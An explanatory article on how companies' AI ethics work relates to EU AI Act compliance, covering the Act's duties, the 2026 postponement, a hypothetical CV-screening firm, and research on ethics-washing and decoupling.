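# AI ethics and legal compliance inside organisations: how companies adapt to the EU AI Act, and whether ethics work becomes compliance work

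## Company AI ethics and the EU AI Act: the background

AI ethics inside a company is the work of judging whether an AI system is acceptable, and changing or stopping it if it is not. Companies usually call the roles, rules and tools for this work "responsible AI". Large technology firms began setting these up in the late 2010s. No AI-specific law required them to, although general laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety already applied. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), adopted in 2024, made part of this voluntary work a legal duty.

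Companies now do both ethics work and compliance work on AI, often with the same people. Ethics work means judging whether a system is acceptable, regardless of whether the law requires that judgement. Compliance work aims to meet a legal duty and to be able to show that the company met it. Scholars and practitioners disagree about whether compliance work is absorbing ethics work, and the answer depends partly on what companies were doing before the Act and what the Act requires of them.

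### What companies do under the name of AI ethics

Most programmes start from a public list of principles, such as fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. An engineer can't decide which model to ship just from knowing that the company values fairness, so firms add procedures.

At a firm that sells software for sorting job applicants' CVs, for example, the product team might fill in an impact assessment before launch. This is a questionnaire about who the software will affect, what could go wrong, and what the team plans to do about it. If the answers suggest a sensitive use, the case goes to a review board of engineers, lawyers and policy staff, sometimes with outsiders. The board can approve the product or attach conditions. Some boards can also refuse a launch, while others only advise.

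The board will probably want a bias test. Testers run the software on CVs whose owners' sex or ethnic origin they know, then compare the results. If the software passes 40 of every 100 men and 28 of every 100 women, the women's pass rate is 0.7 times the men's. Testers may also compare how often the software rejects qualified women and qualified men. The two measures can give conflicting results, and somebody has to choose which gap matters and how large a gap is too large. A test for ethnic bias also needs data on ethnic origin, which European data protection law allows companies to process only on narrow grounds.

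Documentation records the results. The best-known format is the model card, a short document that gives a model's intended use, its performance for different groups of people, and its known limits. Researchers at Google proposed it in the late 2010s. Similar sheets describe where a data set came from and what it leaves out.

Some companies also place ethics advisers inside product teams, where they can attend design meetings and raise objections while the design is still open. A review board tends to see a product when it is nearly finished and changes are expensive. Programmes vary widely in size, and in a small firm one person may do all of this work.

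### From the 2019 guidelines to a law

The EU's own path also began with voluntary ethics. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with members from universities, companies and civil society. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines set out seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
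- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

A list of questions came with them, so that a company could assess its own systems. Nobody had to use it.

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere mostly stayed with guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The adopted text, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), explicitly draws on the expert group's work. Recital 27, one of the numbered reasons that precede the law's articles, names all seven of the group's requirements.

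Several of the seven requirements now have their own article in the Act. Human agency and oversight became Article 14, on human oversight. Technical robustness and safety became Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The data governance half of the third requirement became Article 10, while privacy stayed mainly under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Act leaves most of societal and environmental well-being to voluntary codes of conduct, plus a request for technical standards on energy use.

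### How the Act is built

The AI Act is modelled on EU product safety law. The maker of an AI system, like the maker of a toy or a lift, must show before sale that the product meets the requirements and then put the CE mark on it. How much a company must do depends on what the system is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, divides AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none.

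The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons.

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out in full the two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies when the AI is a safety component of a product covered by EU safety law, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside check before sale. AI used in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second applies when the AI has a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, credit and law enforcement, and includes software that sorts CVs.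 A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must then document its reasoning and register the system. This exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

A third group of rules sets transparency requirements for systems that interact with people or generate content. A fourth covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude and that other companies build into their own systems.

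A company's duties under the Act depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. The firm that sells the CV software is the provider, and the employer that buys it is the deployer. An employer becomes a provider, with heavier duties, if it puts its own name on the software, modifies it substantially, or repurposes a tool that wasn't high-risk for a high-risk use. The Act covers providers anywhere who sell into the EU, and providers and deployers abroad if people use the system's output in the EU. It excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research.

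### What the articles ask a company to do

Article 4, on AI literacy, requires all providers and deployers of AI systems, whatever the risk level, to take measures to help their staff understand the systems they work with. The article's wording changed in 2026, as described below.

The provider of a high-risk system has the longest list:

- Article 9, risk management: identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, act on them, and repeat this over the system's whole life. The provider tests against measures and thresholds that it set in advance. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the article gives no figure for what that means.
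- Article 10, data: use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider also examines the data for bias that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and takes steps to correct it.
- Article 11, technical documentation: write, before sale, a file from which an authority can check the system against the requirements, and keep it current. Smaller firms may use a simplified form.
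- Article 12, records: build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- Article 13, information for deployers: supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.
- Article 14, human oversight: design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The overseer must also be in a position to stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.
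- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: reach an appropriate level of each, declare the accuracy figures, and protect the system against errors and attacks such as tampering with training data.
- Article 17, quality management: keep written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, incident reports and record-keeping, along with a framework that sets out what managers and other staff answer for.
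- Article 72, post-market monitoring: after sale, collect and analyse information on how the system performs in use, following a written plan.

Several of the AI Act's requirements resemble work that responsible AI teams already do. The risk process in Article 9 is similar to an impact assessment, Article 10 calls for a form of bias examination, and a good model card already contains some of what Articles 11 and 13 require. The Act does not require other responsible AI practices, such as having an ethics review board or placing ethics advisers in product teams.

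Deployers of high-risk systems have fewer duties, mostly in Article 26. The employer that buys the CV software must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It must monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

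Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a hiring tool doesn't have to do one. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use it, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what happens if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then sends the results to the supervising authority. If it has already written a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, it may refer to that assessment or copy the relevant parts.

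The transparency duties in Article 50 apply well beyond high-risk systems. In the Council of the EU text, providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that a machine can detect it as artificial. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them.

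A separate chapter of the Act covers providers of general-purpose models. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft and attack.

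### Standards, conformity assessment and fines

The articles are general. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, and Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data without saying how to measure it. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, any company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

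Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one must document in its quality management system how it will meet the requirements. If suitable standards are not produced, the Commission can adopt its own common specifications, which have the same effect. Critics object that this arrangement leaves questions about people's rights to technical committees.

Conformity assessment is the check that a system meets the requirements. For most uses on the Annex III list, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself, which the Act calls internal control. A provider of biometric systems must use a notified body (an independent organisation with official authority to assess products) unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. AI inside regulated products follows the assessment procedure already set by the relevant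 product law. Once a system passes, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark, and keeps the paperwork available to authorities for ten years. If the system is substantially modified, it must be assessed again.

Fines have ceilings that depend on the breach. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a legal reference page, gives them as follows:

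| Breach | Ceiling in euros | Ceiling as share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 35 million | 7% |
| Most other duties of providers and deployers | 15 million | 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | 7.5 million | 1% |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 15 million | 3% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to companies just above medium size for most breaches.

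National authorities enforce most of the Act. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. When supervising those systems, it can enter business premises, examine records and question staff.

### The timetable since July 2026

The Act was designed to apply in stages. Duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The EU postponed both through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to start. Its recitals attribute the change to delays in standards, guidance and the setting up of national authorities to supervise companies. The Commission had wanted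 the new start to depend on when standards and guidance were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties in Article 50; the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
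| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that produces sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of output by generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

As of 5 December 2026, the rules in the first four rows apply, but the high-risk duties in the last two rows, which include Articles 9 to 15, 17, 26 and 27, do not. Article 72 is outside the postponed chapters, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The maker of CV software has therefore gained sixteen months to prepare.

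A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The main high-risk regime no longer covers AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

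The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty, though summaries of the change differ. The Commission had first proposed dropping the duty on companies, and Parliament objected, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The old Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. The new version, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, and states that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

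Article 4 is still binding, so a company that does nothing is in breach, but it now requires effort rather than a particular result. A company that gives its recruiters suitable training on the CV software complies even if one of them learns little. A&O Shearman call this an obligation of means, which fits the wording. Companies must still match the measures to their staff's knowledge, the setting in which staff use the system, and the people on whom they use it.

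The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, where they strictly needed it to find and correct bias. An amendment, the new Article 4a, extends that permission to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk. Companies may use such data only if other data, including synthetic data, is inadequate for the purpose. They must restrict access to it, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, and record why they needed it. The article does not oblige those newly covered to look for bias, so under the Act these tests are optional for a company whose system is not high-risk.

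## What it would mean for ethics work to become compliance work

A firm can run the same bias test on two products, with the same staff and code, when the law requires the test for only one. The activity alone therefore can't show whether a team is doing ethics work or compliance work. The difference lies in the team's goal, the question it is asking, and when it considers the job finished.

| | Ethics work | Compliance work |
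|---|---|---|
| Aim | An acceptable system, or no system | A legal duty met, with proof |
| Question | Should we sell this, in this form? | What must we do here, and can we show that we did it? |
| Stopping point | The team judges the system acceptable, or the company changes or drops it | The company has met the duty and the file is complete |

Either kind of work can start again. New facts may reopen an ethical judgement, and legal duties continue after launch.

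Most people who do this work want both to comply with the law and to make sure the system treats people well. An outsider can't tell their motives from a spreadsheet, but can more easily observe when they stop working. Sooner or later, a team will complete the compliance file while someone on it still thinks the system treats people badly. If the team stops there, it is treating ethics work as compliance work.

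Both definitions are descriptive, and neither implies that the work is good. An ethics team can deliberate at length over a trivial feature or reach the wrong judgement, and a compliance officer can keep a harmful product off the market.

### Two older distinctions

In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2018) separates hard ethics from soft ethics. Hard ethics is moral argument that helps to make or change the law. It can conclude that a person ought to break the law, and Floridi's example is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Soft ethics concerns what to do beyond what existing rules require, without breaking or trying to change them. Floridi calls it "post-compliance ethics". He compares the law to the rules of a game, from which a player learns which moves are legal but not which of them are good.

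The EU expert group whose guidelines contributed to the AI Act was doing hard ethics, and so is a company engineer who argues on moral grounds in a standards committee. An ethics team that turns down a lawful product is doing soft ethics.

Compliance work on the Act, if a company does it properly, already involves ethical judgement, because somebody has to decide what the Act's general wording means for a particular product. Floridi himself gives soft ethics a part in interpreting the law, so the term "post-compliance" is misleading if it suggests that the legal work comes first and the ethics afterwards.

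Floridi also argues that soft ethics is enough only in places such as the EU, where he thinks the law generally respects human rights. If the law itself is at fault, people need hard ethics to change it.

In *Soft Ethics* (2018), a shorter companion piece, Floridi adds a commercial reason for going beyond the law: a company can avoid actions that the public will reject "even if they are not illegal". This reason is weaker when the public is less likely to find out.

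In her 1994 article *Managing for Organizational Integrity*, Lynn Sharp Paine of Harvard Business School distinguished two ways companies manage conduct. A compliance strategy aims to prevent lawbreaking. Its standards come from outside the company, lawyers usually lead it, and it relies on monitoring and penalties. An integrity strategy aims to make responsible conduct possible, by standards the company has chosen for itself. Managers lead it with lawyers' help and build the standards into ordinary decisions. They keep the audits and penalties, so an integrity strategy includes compliance and goes further. In a later chapter, Paine argues that the distinction "is still valid, though not as widely understood as it should be". Other researchers have surveyed employees under both kinds of programme.

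Management scholars often place Paine's two strategies at opposite ends of a line. *Approaches to Ethics Management in the Public Sector* (2005) calls this the dominant framework and proposes four types instead, partly because a line encourages "deterministic thinking". In AI ethics too, a company can do more of both compliance and ethics work, or less of both, so the claim that law shrinks ethics work needs evidence. On a single line, the claim would be true by definition, because every step towards compliance would be a step away from ethics.

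### A CV-screening team before and after the Act

A hypothetical firm of 60 people sells software for sorting CVs. Two data scientists, a product manager and an ethics lead review each version before release.

In the year before the high-risk duties apply, they test a new version and find that it passes 40 of every 100 men and 28 of every 100 women. They trace most of the gap to a feature that marks applicants down for career breaks longer than six months. When they remove the feature and test again, 38 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women pass. The release slips by three weeks, and the only records are a message thread and a spreadsheet.

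This meets all three parts of the definition of ethics work. The team wanted an acceptable product, asked whether this one was acceptable, and stopped when they thought it was. However, discrimination law already bound the employers who would buy the software, and the product manager may have had those customers in mind.

From 2 December 2027 the firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the bias test becomes part of its legal duties. The team has to set its own threshold, and requires the women's pass rate to be at least 0.8 times the men's, a rule of thumb from American employment practice. The next version passes 39 men and 32 women, which gives a ratio of 0.82.

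The file is complete. One of the data scientists knows which feature causes the remaining gap and could remove it in two days. If the team releases the software without this fix because 0.82 is above 0.8, it does no ethics work beyond its compliance work. If it takes the two days, it is still doing ethics work, and the same test has served both purposes. A careful lawyer would also want the fix, because meeting the firm's own threshold may not satisfy its duty under Article 9 to deal with the remaining risk.

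The Act also allows this team to use data on applicants' ethnic origin to test for bias, within limits. Previously, the team had tested only for bias by sex, because it had no data on ethnic origin and no clear right to use any.

Suppose a later version has nearly equal pass rates by sex, ethnic origin, age and disability, but gives low scores to people who have been out of work for more than a year, because such people in the training data left their new jobs sooner. The EU's discrimination directives do not list unemployment as a protected ground. The firm's lawyers also consider fundamental rights and conclude that the feature is lawful, although another lawyer might disagree.

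The ethics lead still thinks it is wrong. Most of the large employers in one region use the software, so an applicant who fails at one will probably fail at the others. The software would then prolong the unemployment it marks people down for.

No compliance work remains on this feature. The law allows the firm to sell the software, but the ethics lead thinks it shouldn't, which is the situation Floridi's soft ethics covers. The team could remove the feature and accept less accurate predictions, let employers switch it off, or ask managers to withdraw the product. If the team wants competitors to stop as well, it has to argue for a change in the law, which is hard ethics. Floridi's commercial reason is little help here, because rejected applicants seldom learn which feature counted against them.

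The product manager can fairly reply that employers have a real interest in recruits who stay, that legislators could have protected unemployed people and did not, and that nobody elected the ethics lead. The definitions can't settle that argument, and managers may well hear both sides and keep the feature for the sake of sales. Even then, the Act would not have turned ethics work into compliance work, since managers overruled ethics staff long before it existed. That change would have happened if nobody raised the objection because the firm had rebuilt its review form around the Act's articles and left no place for it.

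### Four changes that people call "becoming compliance"

People who complain that AI ethics is turning into compliance may mean any of four changes, and the CV team could go through one without the others.

The same work may gain a written record. The team removes the career-break feature as before and also writes down why. This takes hours, but no ethical question disappears, and a new colleague or an authority can check the reasoning. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) reports something similar at a small AI startup where Jarvers was also the governance officer. The researchers took 14 requirements drawn from the Act to the startup's developers, who judged that their current practice already satisfied some of them. None of the startup's products was high-risk, so the developers did not have to convince an authority.

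Ethics work may move to the legal department, where a compliance manager takes over the review and data scientists run tests at her request. Whether the work suffers depends on her powers and on what she understands. If she can block a release and the ethics lead could only advise, applicants may be better off. If she can't interpret the test results, she has to rely on whoever produced them, and she may not pursue doubts that nobody has put in legal terms.

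Ethics work may narrow to what the law requires. A company might keep testing its system for differences by sex and ethnic origin but stop asking how it treats unemployed people. If the dropped question mattered, this is a loss, and it is hard to detect because the documentation covers only the tests that the company ran.

Finally, the work may continue only for show. The team runs the test because the file must contain a result, but would release the software whatever the result was. This box-ticking, or symbolic compliance, leaves the ethical question unanswered and fails to meet the firm's legal duty, so strictly speaking it is no longer compliance work either.

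Documenting ethics work is not a loss, and moving it to the legal department may or may not be one. The claim that ethics work becomes compliance work is therefore worth testing mainly by checking whether the work becomes narrower and whether it is done for show.

### The conversion claim in five premises

The claim is that once law covers AI ethics, ethics work shrinks to compliance work. Set out as an argument, it has five premises:

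1. Companies did ethics work that changed products before any law required it.
2. Legal duties steer that work towards what a company can evidence.
3. Regulators, courts and managers then accept the evidence in place of results.
4. Staff, money and authority move to the people who produce the evidence.
5. Companies drop the questions that the law doesn't require them to ask.

The claim would fail if its first or last premise were false, that is, if companies did little ethics work before the law or if they still ask questions outside it. The three premises in between describe how the law is supposed to shrink ethics work. One of them could be false and ethics work could still shrink for another reason, such as an overworked team running out of time.

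*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of what companies were doing beforehand. It reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025, and five of its nine authors are at Microsoft. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had were often reacting to a public incident or depended on one determined colleague. Studies from 2023 onwards describe established testing procedures and dedicated roles.

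That pattern counts somewhat against the first premise. Much of the organised work appeared after the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so some of it may have been preparation for a law rather than a free choice. Records showing that ethics reviews before the law seldom changed or stopped a product would be more direct evidence against the premise. The literature review can't provide such records because most of its studies rely on interviews in which practitioners describe their own work.

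The argument for the second premise is that an authority can inspect a test report but not a conversation in which an engineer talked a colleague out of a bad idea, so a company that fears a fine will put its spare time into the report. However, developers at the startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied gave priority to requirements that helped users or their own development work, and regarded requirements aimed at verification as box-ticking. The premise would look wrong if teams under a legal duty kept up work that leaves little trace, such as talking to rejected applicants, and changed products as often as before.

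Evidence of compliance can replace results only if somebody with power accepts it instead. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which draws on the views of industry professionals, reports that financial incentives lead auditors and internal teams to put approvals ahead of rigorous assessment in some cases. Courts may also come to accept companies' own compliance structures as the meaning of the law, a process that the sociologist Lauren Edelman named legal endogeneity. If an authority punished the CV firm because its software discriminated, even though its file was complete, that would suggest that results still count. Nobody can observe yet whether this happens under the Act's high-risk rules.

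The fourth premise is about organisation charts and budgets, so it should be the easiest to check. It is false if ethics staff keep their posts and their say over launches after the duties take effect, or gain more of both. Job titles are not enough to decide this, because Deng and colleagues find more specialised posts in recent years but also that more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI work low priority.

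Examples of dropped questions are easy to find, but they support the fifth premise less than they seem to, because questions are also dropped for reasons other than legal compliance. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 police officers, researchers, company staff and members of civil society organisations involved with AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. Many held sincere ethical commitments, but some of their concerns ended up "narrowed, deferred or left unrealised". Do-Ngoc and Carmel trace this to the interviewees' professions, roles and institutions, of which legal compliance is only one part.

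When staff stop asking an ethical question, that is weak evidence that ethics work has become compliance work without evidence that a legal duty led them to stop. A fair test would compare one company before and after the duty took effect, or its high-risk products with its other products. If staff raised as many questions beyond the law's requirements where the duty applied as where it did not, that would cast doubt on the premise that legal duties displace such questions.

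### The rival view

On the rival view, ethics work was weak because it was voluntary. The CV team could delay its release by three weeks only as long as managers allowed it, and a competitor that skipped the test could sell first. Managers could also have dissolved the team in a bad quarter without breaking any law. Now that there is a legal duty, the ethics lead can tell managers that they may not sell the product and that they risk a fine if they do, and the competitor must do the same tests.

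On this view, the main benefit is the evidence that the conversion claim treats as a distraction. A private judgement protects applicants only if the people who make it are good and powerful. If the judgement is written down, an authority can check it and the firm has a reason to reach one it can defend. A duty that an authority can enforce is therefore worth more than an unenforceable promise, even if the duty requires less. Legislators also have a better claim than a firm's employees to decide which risks the public must accept.

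Practitioners' accounts support this view. Across the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners often cite legal risk to persuade managers to pay for responsible AI work, and the argument works best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. The prospect of a law alone can lead companies to write policies, create jobs and set budgets before anyone enforces it. The review also suggests that box-ticking has another cause, since some practitioners fear that a lack of time and staff is turning their work into an empty exercise. If they are right, a legal duty that brought more funding would make the work less empty.

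Companies don't always fund the work they have a duty to do, however. Deng and colleagues describe a few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies there often made fairness testing a formal requirement, but rarely gave it systematic support or assigned people with the expertise to do it. More findings like these would count against the rival view, as would a rise in spending on documentation with no rise in the number of products that companies change or stop, or a long period without enforcement.

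Both views may be right about different companies. A firm that has never tested its CV software will have to start, and women who apply through it will probably benefit. The four reviewers who used to keep working until they were satisfied may learn to stop at 0.8. Whether applicants as a whole do better depends on how many firms of each kind there were before the law, which is why the first premise matters so much.

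## Ethics-washing and the gap between principles and practice

The claim that ethics work becomes compliance work assumes that companies did ethics work, and that it changed products, before any law required it. In 2018 and 2019, well before the AI Act, several critics disputed this, arguing that corporate ethics was mostly a way to look responsible and avoid legislation. If they were right, there is little ethics work for the Act to shrink. Researchers have since interviewed many of the people companies hired to do this work. These employees' accounts are less damning than the critics' but still not very encouraging.

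### The charge of ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means advertising a concern for ethics that a company doesn't act on. Greenwashing is the same practice applied to the environment. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term "ethics-washing" to a talk the internet-law scholar Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018.

Wagner criticises policymakers more than any single company. In his account, they agreed that they had to do something about new technology, couldn't agree on what, and settled on ethics because it was easier than regulating. He argues that an ethical framework that lets a company go beyond the law can also give it an opportunity to ignore the law. He describes a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had been at the centre of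 a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, which she blamed on the British government.

He also criticised the European Commission for planning AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is law, but nobody could enforce the guidelines in court. He asked why the Commission did not simply call for companies to respect the rights in the Charter.

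Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, made the charge as one of the 52 members of the expert group that wrote those guidelines. His essay appeared in April 2019, just after they came out, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints extracts. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said he was not proud of the compromise, though he also called them the best document on the subject in the world. He wrote that, in talk of trustworthy AI, ethics debates served as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy".

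Later that month, *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (Times Higher Education, 2019) reported Metzinger's broader accusation that technology firms were paying for academic work on AI ethics to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment. The two had worked together on passages that the group left out of the final text, so their accounts are not independent.

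The guidelines did not prevent regulation in Europe, if anyone hoped they would. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and the Act draws on the group's seven requirements. The ethics debate may have delayed or softened the law, but nobody can show what the Commission would have done without that debate.

Wagner did not think all technology ethics was a sham. He proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously:

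- It involves outside stakeholders early and regularly.
- It provides for independent external oversight.
- It makes clear how and why people took each decision.
- It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify the choice.
- It does not replace human rights.
- It states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

These are sensible, but none of them asks whether a product changed. A company could meet all six and never alter a launch.

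Later scholars tried to define ethics-washing. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, found only 20 English-language documents in a large academic database that used the term in their titles, abstracts or keywords, and 15 that defined it. In all the definitions, a company signals a commitment to ethics, but its intentions or behaviour fall short. A company that behaves badly without advertising its ethics is therefore not ethics-washing. Biddle and colleagues judge by behaviour alone, because outsiders can't observe intentions. The early critics' use of the term also includes a purpose, which is to gain trust or avert regulation by presenting ethical commitments to outsiders without acting on them.

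The best-known example is a council of outside advisers that Google announced on 26 March 2019 to consider hard cases under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. Its members were unpaid and would have met four times a year to give advice that Google's development teams were free to ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days, when people inside and outside the company objected to some of its members. Critics said that Google would have gained credit for the council without giving it any influence. That is a reasonable inference from the council's design, but it was dissolved before anyone could test it.

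### Bietti's objection

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that technology companies ethics-wash, but she objects to how their critics responded, which she calls ethics bashing. These critics reduced ethics to the boards, self-regulation schemes and stakeholder groups that companies had set up in its name, and dismissed it along with them.

Bietti finds three misunderstandings behind this: that ethics is a communications strategy, a façade for bad behaviour; that moral philosophy competes with political representation and organising; and that philosophers overcomplicate problems that need practical answers. She instead describes ethics as a mode of inquiry that can evaluate competing policies, including self-regulation.

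Her objection is strong because the charge of ethics-washing is itself a moral judgement. Anyone who calls Google's council a sham must have some idea of what a serious council would do and why that matters. Ethics bashing also does practical harm. If staff learn to treat every moral argument as public relations, the law is the only standard left. In the CV firm, colleagues would dismiss the ethics lead's objection to marking down unemployed applicants once the lawyers had cleared the feature. Ethics work would then narrow to what the law requires, partly because of the law itself and partly because of the critics of ethics-washing.

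Bietti defends moral reasoning, but her defence doesn't show that companies did much of it. A company can employ excellent philosophers and still release a product even if they object to it.

### Decoupling

A company may also fail to act on its principles without anyone intending to deceive. Sociologists call this decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policies and what its staff do. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a school where the head introduces a plan to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom, so lessons may not follow the plan. They also describe a gap between means and ends, in which staff carry out the policy but it has little effect on the intended outcome.

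One of the study's interviewees, given the pseudonym Siva, was a director at a large technology company that had a fairness team. Almost everything he oversaw required automation, but he had never consulted the team. He said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, and he seems to have believed this, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Nothing in the company's launch process directed him to the fairness team.

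*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) gives an example of the gap between means and ends. An ethics team got its fairness measure built into the system its company used to compare versions of a product. The policy was in force and engineers could see the numbers, but a staff member said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

Decoupling and ethics-washing can occur together. Siva's company would be doing both if it cited its fairness team to reassure legislators while managers knew that directors ignored the team. The distinction matters for the claim that ethics work becomes compliance work, because a company that only ethics-washes has no ethics work for the law to convert. In a decoupled company, people do judge whether systems are acceptable, but their judgements often don't affect the product. A legal duty could redirect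 that work or give it the influence it lacked.

Biddle and colleagues judge whether an ethics office is merely symbolic by asking whether it has power. An office has power if it handles uncertainties that matter to the company, if nobody else could easily replace it, and if closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main work. An investigator could ask whether the office is allowed to refuse a project and whether it has ever done so. An office with power may still be too small for the company, waive its reviews when a deadline is close, or help to cover up misconduct.

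### What ethics staff told interviewers

Ali and colleagues spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Most worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology and consulting firms. The smallest of these firms had about 6,000 employees. Four interviewees worked in machine learning and had no ethics role.

The ethics staff said that colleagues were mostly friendly and that senior managers gave them too little support. Ethics staff usually couldn't require a change, so they had to persuade people. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they prioritised the launch date. Teams often came for advice after training a model, when changes were hard to make.

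Targets were another obstacle. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a risky feature alone would cost more than restraining it, but he never saw anyone produce such proof. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams, and each time staff lost contacts they had spent time winning over.

One interviewee recommended fairness tools to engineers, who asked him what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. Often neither the law nor research gave a clear answer. Engineers wanted a number to stop at before the AI Act existed, so the CV team that stops at 0.8 may not have learned the habit from the Act.

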